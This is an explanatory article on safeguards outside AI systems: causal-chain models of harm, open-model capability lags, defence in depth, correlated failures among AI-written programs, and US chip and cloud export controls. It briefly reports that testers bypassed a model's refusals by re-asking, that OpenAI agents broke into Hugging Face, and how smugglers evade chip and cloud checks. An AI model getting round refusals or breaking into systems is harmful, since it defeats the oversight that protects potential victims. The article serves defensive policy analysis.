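# External safeguards against AI misuse and damage

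## What external safeguards are and where they act

External safeguards against AI misuse and damage are laws, institutions and infrastructure outside an AI system that restrict how people use it, or limit the harm when someone misuses it or it fails. Examples include banks holding back suspicious payments and suppliers of synthetic DNA checking what their customers order. Internal safeguards are measures a developer builds into the model or its service, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or filtering what users type and what the model returns.

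An attempted fraud shows where developer safeguards and external safeguards act. A criminal who wants confidential files from an arms manufacturer uses a general-purpose language model to write emails to its employees, tailoring each one to look like a note from a colleague, a technique known as spear phishing. The model may refuse, a filter may catch the request, or the developer's staff may notice the pattern and close his account. Once he has sent the emails, or if he uses a model with none of these measures, only safeguards outside the developer's control can stop him. The manufacturer may have kept its staff directory off the web, leaving him few names to write to. Mail software may flag the messages, and a browser may block the false login page. If an employee gives away a password, opening the sensitive files may still require a colleague's approval. Even if the thief gets in, some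 of the documents he takes may be fakes that the company planted to mislead him.

### The causal chain

The phishing case comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate a general scheme. The paper divides the route from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps and sorts countermeasures by the step each one comes just before.

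| Step | What happens | In the phishing case | Measures that act just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer creates a capability | A company trains a model that writes convincing email | Leaving out a dangerous capability; training the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The capability reaches users | The company opens the model to customers | Gradual release; closing the accounts of abusers |
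| Use | Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm | The criminal generates his messages | Avoidance: hiding staff contact details; a credible threat of punishment |
| Initial harm | The first harmful event occurs | He gains access to the files | Defence: staff training, warnings on suspect mail, approval by other employees |
| Impact | Further damage follows | He sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: planted false documents; keeping staff with the relevant know-how from working for that state |

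Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive. Defence tries to prevent or reduce the first harm once that use occurs. Remedy reduces the damage that follows the first harm. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the fact, because their main effect is to deter people who have not yet acted.

The labels depend on which event one picks as the initial harm. In the table, that event is access to the files, so the rule that a second employee must approve access is a defence. Someone studying stolen passwords would call the password theft the initial harm, and the same rule would become a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise fixing a specific use, harm or impact first and working out the other steps from there. The choice is even more open for accidents, because there is no attacker's plan whose first success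 could count as the initial harm. In one of their examples, institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI systems because each step looks efficient, and the initial harm is that nobody can oversee the decisions any longer.

Access controls, which limit who may obtain an AI system or the chips to build one, act early on the chain. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two steps "capability-modifying" and reserve "adaptation" for the last three, so by their definition access controls are not adaptation. They can still be external safeguards, because whether a safeguard is internal or external depends on who controls it. A developer that admits only vetted customers is applying an internal safeguard, while a government that restricts chip exports or a cloud company that checks who rents its machines is applying an external one. These external controls keep working when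 a developer is careless or is itself the danger. Their effect resembles avoidance, since they withhold something that the harmful use requires. Like the developer's own controls, they do little about a capability that has already spread.

### Why internal safeguards leave a gap

The clearest gap is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the problem in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training stays in the model, but people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers rarely needed to do this. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally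 refused their hacking tasks, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A developer also cannot recall a release, because copies remain on private machines.

Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, also have gaps in their safeguards. Users can "jailbreak" them by finding inputs that get around the safeguards, and thieves or careless insiders can leak the weights. Bernardi and colleagues cite evidence of this from 2023 and 2024, but some of it is weak. Their example of a leak is Meta's Llama, whose weights appeared online a week after Meta offered them to researchers on request. Meta controlled that research release loosely, so the leak is little evidence of how well a company today can guard a model it intends to keep private.

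Their argument about cost has held up better. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. Each new developer chooses its own safeguards, and some choose none. A government that tried to supervise them all would have to supervise smaller and smaller firms, and perhaps eventually individuals.

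A safeguard that blocks a capability also blocks its good uses, even when it works perfectly. Removing a model's knowledge of virology would hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but also students and the scientists who fight disease. The problem is harder with phishing, since a fraudulent email and an honest one may require the same writing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model would need to know a great deal about the user and the situation to judge the user's intent, and that giving it that much personal data would create a new security hole. They grant that internal safeguards make misuse harder for casual wrongdoers. But the defences that work best against phishing (mail filters, browser protections, operating-system security and staff training) do not restrict the writing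 of email. They were developed to stop human fraudsters and work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

### How much time there is to prepare

New capabilities usually appear first in closed models, so the developer's safeguards apply and defenders have time to prepare until open models catch up. Researchers estimate this lag by finding the first closed model that matched a given open model and measuring the time between their releases. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months for models released since January. It measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

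Later estimates are similar. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). The engineer Sebastian Raschka has compared models released up to December 2026 on one fixed index. Most open models trailed by two to six months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by only 64 days, according to Head Topics, a news site that condensed a Japanese report on his work. That account is second-hand, but it fits with the scores the programmer Simon Willison noted when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, shortly before its weights were released. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leading closed model.

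Open models' estimated lag behind closed ones is a little longer for hacking, the skill that matters most to many defenders. In July 2026, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The top open model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short security tasks as a closed model released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older, though AISI treats these tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI's US government counterpart, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but still well short of the strongest American closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI and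 Epoch use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap in hacking is still closing.

All these figures could be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap of four months is really seven or eight. The analysis also notes that the gap could be overstated, since testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Not everyone who can download an open model can run it. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised processors, and the best open model that fits on a single one trails the top-ranked model by 23 points, as Tom's Hardware reports. A lone fraudster would have to rent the large model from a hosting company, which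 could in principle check how it was used.

Still, all of these estimates leave only months to prepare before open models catch up. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. At a lag of four to seven months, open models of similar strength would follow between August and November, though AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat those particular jumps. Society usually responds more slowly than this. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. A software company can repair a known flaw in a few months, but a legislature will seldom pass and enforce a new law in that time, so much of the work has to begin before the capability exists. Bernardi and colleagues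 cite DARPA, the US military's research agency, which funded work to harden infrastructure because it expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

Such preparation builds what is usually called resilience, the ability of a society or organisation to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt, by which they mean repeatedly identifying risks, finding and assessing possible responses, putting the best into practice and measuring whether they work. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that the term is controversial and cites an older definition about how communities cope with outside stresses. Narayanan and Kapoor use a definition from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, in which a resilient system can change a good deal, without returning to its former state, as long as it protects what people most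 value in it.

### Restrict the capability or strengthen society

Hardly anyone objects to resilience, but people disagree about whether it should come first or whether governments should concentrate on keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize resilience and reject "nonproliferation", their word for policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. Their latest case for this is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. It relies on how quickly rivals catch up. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, they write, but were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Its core methods are public, and rivals catch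 up within months. To hold them off for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and eventually decide what companies and researchers may publish. The policy would still depend on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a country that had relied on it with few other defenses.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers as a precedent. These programs feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders benefited greatly, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Training AI models to be useless at finding flaws would take that tool away from defenders, while a determined attacker could train their own model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the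 earlier transition was not smooth, recalling that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Those who would restrict capabilities at the source answer that in some fields attack is easier than defence, so a tool available to both sides helps the attacker more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot, and concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Kapoor and Narayanan's own work lends this some support. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly because they must build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Attackers, they note, can skip these steps, but a hospital that wants to defend itself with AI must go through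 them.

Two further arguments favour restriction. First, a release is permanent. A government that delays a model for too long can release it later, but nobody can recall published weights, so it may be wiser to err on the side of delay when the stakes are very high. This argument draws on AISI's description of that permanence, though AISI does not itself call for a ban. Second, Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's argument that AI models develop abilities even their developers did not foresee, and that a society can hardly build defences against something no one has thought of. Biology is the greatest worry, since a pathogen could spread widely before a vaccine was ready. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and that checks on those steps help whether or not an attacker used AI.

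In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos calls that overstated. Hugging Face employs people who work with such models every day, so its success is poor evidence that a hospital or a small town's water utility could do the same.

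In practice the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend gradual release for the same reason and treat the two approaches as complements. The camps still disagree about how far a government should go to extend a delay of a few months to a few years, and whether the weakest defenders would use the extra time. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never says where his restrictions would stop. They are nearly as critical of their own side's prospects, because resilience needs many public bodies to legislate, spend money and share information, which the US federal government does badly. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be "at real risk" in the meantime.

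## How layers of protection combine and how they are tested

Defence in depth is the use of several different layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to disaster. In the phishing case, the thief has to get past a mail filter, a browser warning and a colleague's approval. How much this helps depends largely on whether the layers tend to fail together. Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did.

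### Levels of defence in a nuclear plant

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually cited as INSAG-10, sets out the standard scheme of five levels of protection, each of which takes over if the one before it fails. It comes from the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that promotes the safe use of nuclear power.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
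|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation under control | Control and limiting systems; inspection |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Built-in safety systems; accident procedures |
| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse and limit its effects | Extra equipment; accident management by staff |
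| 5 | Limit the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation |

Prevention takes priority because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state, so measures taken later are less dependable. The group still requires emergency plans for the surrounding population, no matter how unlikely a release is.

The IAEA group calls the independence of the levels a key element. It pays special attention to fires, floods and earthquakes, because one such event can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. This is a common-cause failure, in which several levels fail for the same reason. Engineers guard against it by physically separating backup systems, so one fire cannot reach them all, and by using different designs, so one mistake does not affect them all.

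At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. The plant had several sources of power, but a single wave could reach nearly all of them. *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide for regulators from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, says the accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth is. But regulators kept the concept, and in 2024 the IAEA's advisory group again called it a fundamental principle of nuclear safety.

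Protecting a plant against intruders is harder to divide into levels. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire points out that the barriers around a site are not independent, since they only detect or delay an intruder and someone still has to respond. Detection, delay and response must all work, and if each succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Similarly, an alert about a suspicious bank transfer helps only if someone can stop the money in time.

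The best-known picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice of cheese, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Holes can come from mistakes by the people directly involved or from what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor design, which can go unnoticed for years. Reason developed the model for accidents, in which nobody is looking for the holes, whereas an attacker searches for them and can reuse or sell a way through once he has found it.

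### What counts as a layer

A long list of safeguards may contain few real layers of protection. Chemical companies faced this problem when deciding how much credit to give each alarm, valve and shutdown system at a plant. Under their method, layer of protection analysis, which the US-based Center for Chemical Process Safety published in 2001, a safeguard gets full credit only if it passes four tests. It must be specific, meaning that it is there to prevent the particular event under study, such as a tank bursting. It must be independent of whatever starts the event and of every other layer. It must be dependable, which analysts usually take to mean that it fails no more than one time in ten when needed. It must also be auditable, so that inspectors can check that it still works.

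Safeguards can easily fail the independence test by relying on the same component. If a tank's pressure alarm and automatic shutdown both read the same gauge, a stuck gauge disables both, so they count as one layer. A bank has the same problem if it asks for a password and then confirms large transfers by phoning the number in the customer's online profile, because a thief with the password may be able to change that number. General staff training about fraud may be worth its cost, but an analyst would give it little credit as a layer because it is neither specific to one event nor easy to audit.

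### The arithmetic of several layers

Suppose three layers of protection each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. The chance of success is the chance that the first layer misses the attack, times the chance that the second misses what the first has missed, times the chance that the third misses what both have missed. If the layers are independent, getting past one layer doesn't change an attack's chance of getting past the others. Each of the three chances is then 10%, so the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

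Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the failure rates multiply, and all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. That rises to one time in ten if the same conditions defeat all of them, because nine of the techniques then add no protection.

Differences in skill among attackers are enough to make the product rule wrong. If each of three layers has an average miss rate of 10%, but 5% of attackers can pass each layer 80% of the time, the other 95% must pass each layer about 6.3% of the time. The skilled attackers then get through all three layers 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, and the rest about 0.025% of the time. The overall miss rate is about 2.6%, roughly 26 times the 0.1% given by the product rule. Skilled attackers account for 99% of the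 successes.

A fourth layer of the same kind would bring the rate down only to 2.0%, because it would stop a fifth of the skilled attackers who had got past the first three. A much worse layer that missed half of all attacks, regardless of the attacker's skill, would bring the rate down further, to 1.3%.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general correction for two layers, following a model by Eckhardt and Lee. The chance that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when cases that are hard for one layer also tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the two layers together would miss 3.6% of attacks, 1% from the product and 2.6% from the covariance. The covariance can also be negative, and Ghanem notes that Littlewood and Miller showed that layers with deliberately different methods can in principle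 do better than independent ones.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. At q = 0.1%, a hundred attempts give a 9.5% chance of success and a thousand give 63%. A skilled attacker from the example, with q at 51%, has an 88% chance after three attempts. The formula is accurate only if q is the particular attacker's success rate. Using the average of 2.6% would give an unskilled attacker a 93% chance after a hundred attempts, when the real chance is about 2.5%.

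Software makes repeated attempts easy, and AISI's testers got past the refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro simply by asking again. But real attempts are seldom independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and one who repeats a trick that the filter already detects does worse. A safeguard that locks an account after a few failures reduces N, which may be easier than reducing q.

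Extra layers also stop more harmless activity. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) calculate this effect in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* for a system that raises an alarm whenever any layer does. If three independent layers each flag 5% of harmless cases, the system flags 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. When attacks are rare, as among orders for synthetic DNA, most alarms will concern innocent people. A defender could instead wait until two of the three layers agree. By the same arithmetic, that would cut false alarms to 0.7%, but if each layer misses 10% of attacks, it would raise the share of attacks missed by the whole system from 0.1% to 2.8%.

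### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

Software engineers have long used voting to catch errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams' mistakes being independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

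Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

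All the common faults that the researchers had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so being taught together does not explain them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations, including that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone and that ordinary testing may catch the random mistakes first and leave the shared ones behind. If the second explanation is right, layers of a defence that were tested separately and found sound may still share faults.

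Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They warned that their result came from a single application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

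### When AI models share blind spots

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to agents based on 23 models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. In a million test cases, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs as programs written in another language or by another company's agent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

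Voting still helped. Over all possible groups of three programs, the majority answer was wrong an average of 131 times per million cases, compared with 387 for single programs. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures and any two good ones could outvote it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by 12 models for 224 problems and compared the actual gain in reliability from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that possible gain, with average reliability rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.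 Neither study found anything near independence, but both used small, precisely specified tasks, so their percentages may not carry over to security.

Ghanem considers companies that use AI to write software, guard it and search it for flaws, three roles he calls builder, defender and breaker. If one family of models fills all three, the builder tends to write flaws that it treats as normal code, so the defender may overlook them and the breaker may never test for them. Buying from different vendors is weak protection, since vendors train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the builder's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means the checker and builder are independent, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots. Nobody has yet measured this across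 all three roles, and Ghanem presents his claim about them as a hypothesis.

He also considers proof checkers and tools that detect memory errors, which do not learn from the same data as a language model and so do not inherit its blind spots. These tools catch only the faults their makers designed them to catch, and they cannot detect whether the specification itself is wrong. People with similar training also make similar mistakes, as the 1986 experiment showed. Human reviewers are even less independent if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

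Dung and Mai examined whether internal safeguards are likely to fail together. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a developer's refusal to accept the trade-offs safety requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. The classification is theoretical, and nobody has measured how strongly the failures are correlated. It leaves out monitoring and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from the seven techniques. This kind of difference is a good reason to want external safeguards. A bank can hold a payment whether or not the criminal's model was trained to refuse, although the advantage shrinks if the bank screens payments with a similar model.

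### When another layer makes things worse

In the calculations above, adding a layer never lets more attacks through. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack, an added safety device can itself fail and cause an accident. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

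The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to the control of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and later to guards at nuclear sites. He argued that backups can hide faults, because the system keeps running when a part breaks and nobody notices. People may also take less care when they know that someone else is checking. Managers who feel better protected may run the system harder and use up the added safety margin.

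There is some evidence of misplaced reliance on AI. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. A simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues shows that a checker can weaken a system even without being lazy. Three detectors catch 98.4% of attacks, and an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks reviews every alarm. False alarms fall from 14% to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5% because the analyst can dismiss alarms but not add any. The numbers are illustrative, and the loss depends on assuming that the system successfully handles every alarm no human reviews.

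Perrow and Sagan have critics. A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did complicated and dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. The group credited constant training, a willingness to report mistakes and overlapping responsibilities, which are a form of the redundancy that Sagan distrusts. But these organisations had unusual discipline and money, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's theory fits very few accidents, and that ordinary management failings, such as ignored warnings, explain even some of its leading examples.

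Sagan does not claim that redundancy never works, and the replication by Ron and colleagues shows that even strongly correlated versions can be worth combining. INSAG-10 addresses complacency with a rule that having several levels of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing.

Perrow's point about complexity applies less to external safeguards against AI misuse, because a bank and a supplier of synthetic DNA do not interact like the pumps and valves of one reactor. Sagan's point about relying on others may apply more. A DNA supplier can assume that AI developers have already turned dangerous customers away, while the developers assume that suppliers will catch anyone the developers miss.

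### What tests can show

In red-teaming, authorised people try to defeat a safeguard. One successful attack proves that the safeguard has a hole, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it has none. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of attempts get through, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Even then, the result holds only for attackers like the testers. In the earlier example, testers of ordinary skill would find that each layer misses 6.3% of their attempts and would predict that 0.025% get past all three. The true rate, with the skilled 5% included, is about a hundred times higher. Red teams also need to send the same attacks through every layer to measure how often the layers fail together. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures only because they ran every program on the same million cases.

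Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that software on which lives depend must be so reliable that no practical amount of testing can confirm it. They add that experiments also cannot justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is this high. The IAEA's advisers describe a partial solution, which is to give a plant several independent levels of protection. Each level then needs only moderate reliability, and moderate failure rates are high enough to observe. Confidence in the whole plant depends on the levels being independent, which engineers have to ensure mainly through design.

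Exercises test how people respond to an incident. Hospital staff might work through an imagined outbreak, or a bank might rehearse stopping a fraudulent transfer. An exercise can reveal that a decision takes six hours or that nobody has the authority to make it, which testing a filter would not show. But the planners choose the scenario, the participants usually know it is not real, and the result provides little evidence of how often the safeguard would prevent the event.

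Incident records cover real attacks and real mistakes. Nuclear engineers learned from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 how much safety depends on operators and their controls. Near misses, in which one layer failed and another held, are especially useful because over time they show which layers tend to fail together. The records omit successful attacks that nobody noticed and attacks that were abandoned before being tried, and these gaps are hard to correct. A fall in reports can mean less crime or just less reporting.

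Before-and-after comparisons measure whether harm fell after a safeguard was introduced. They can capture effects that tests of the safeguard miss, including deterrence and the movement of criminals to easier targets. But the safeguard may not have caused the fall, because other things change at the same time and governments often act after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. Comparing the trend with the trend in a similar place that did not adopt the safeguard removes part of this error. The method also works only for harms that happen often, so it is suitable for bank fraud but nearly useless for engineered pandemics.

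### Five questions for any safeguard

1. Which step does it block? It may serve as avoidance, defence or remedy. A safeguard that works only when another measure also works, as an alarm needs a response, does not count as a separate layer.
2. Whom does it stop? A good average score may come entirely from unskilled attackers, and a measure against criminals may do nothing about accidents.
3. What failure does it share with other layers? They may depend on the same data, supplier, AI model or power supply, or on the same belief that someone else is checking.
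4. How fast does it act? The answer matters only in comparison with the harm, since a delay of a day is short for a new law and far too long for a bank transfer.
5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? The cost includes money and staff, but also the honest customers it turns away and the privacy they give up.

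## Restricting access to chips and cloud computing

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and serving a popular model to its users takes thousands more. A government can hinder some uses of AI before they begin by controlling who gets this computing power, or "compute". Compute is the best-known chokepoint in AI, meaning a step that most routes to a harm must pass through and that few organisations control.

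*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Inspectors can find it, since a large cluster fills whole buildings and draws as much electricity as a town. Its owner can withhold it, because only one user can have a given chip at a time, whereas anyone can copy a file. Regulators can measure it in operations per second. Finally, few firms supply it. Nvidia designs the chips that make up most of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading chips with tools from a handful of suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. Large American cloud companies hold about 80% of advanced AI compute, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

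All this applies to large amounts of compute. Running one copy of an existing model takes far fewer chips and may require only a single machine.

### Three ways to control access

Export licences are the oldest of the three measures. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips made in Taiwan, because US law applies to foreign products that depend on American technology. Officials consider what the chip can do, who is buying it and where it is going. They may start from a presumption of denial, under which they refuse nearly every application, or judge each case on its merits.

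Requiring a licence to ship chips does not stop a foreign company from renting them in someone else's data centre. Identity checks are meant to address this by making cloud companies find out who their customers are and who owns them, then refuse or report the customers that the rules name. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how a customer can get round such checks by renting through an anonymous shell company, hiding its internet address, or splitting a large job among several data centres so that no single provider sees its full size.

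The third measure is to make chips report where they are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would as drafted allow three methods: inspections, statements by the company that holds the chips, or "pings", signals that a chip sends to reveal its location. One kind of ping relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal covers at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat prolonged silence as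 a reason to investigate.

Inspections that rely on serial numbers can be fooled. In testimony to the House science committee, the technology policy analyst Gregory Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information. According to the investigation, smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines.

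### US rules from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total no publicly known model had reached at the time. His order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough compute to train such a model. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud reporting requirement. It would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious hacking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2026, Tan described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel.

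The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, went much further. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries, and put the weights of some closed models under export control. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

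Trump then loosened the controls on Nvidia's H200, an important chip one generation behind its Blackwell chips. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But the Chinese government, which wants its country's companies to use Chinese chips, restricted the imports. In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said in November,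 without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

That same month BIS introduced a rule on rented compute. The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives access to "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot stay below the limit by spreading its work across them.

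The rule makes chip sellers responsible for their customers' clients. A seller must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its clients and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

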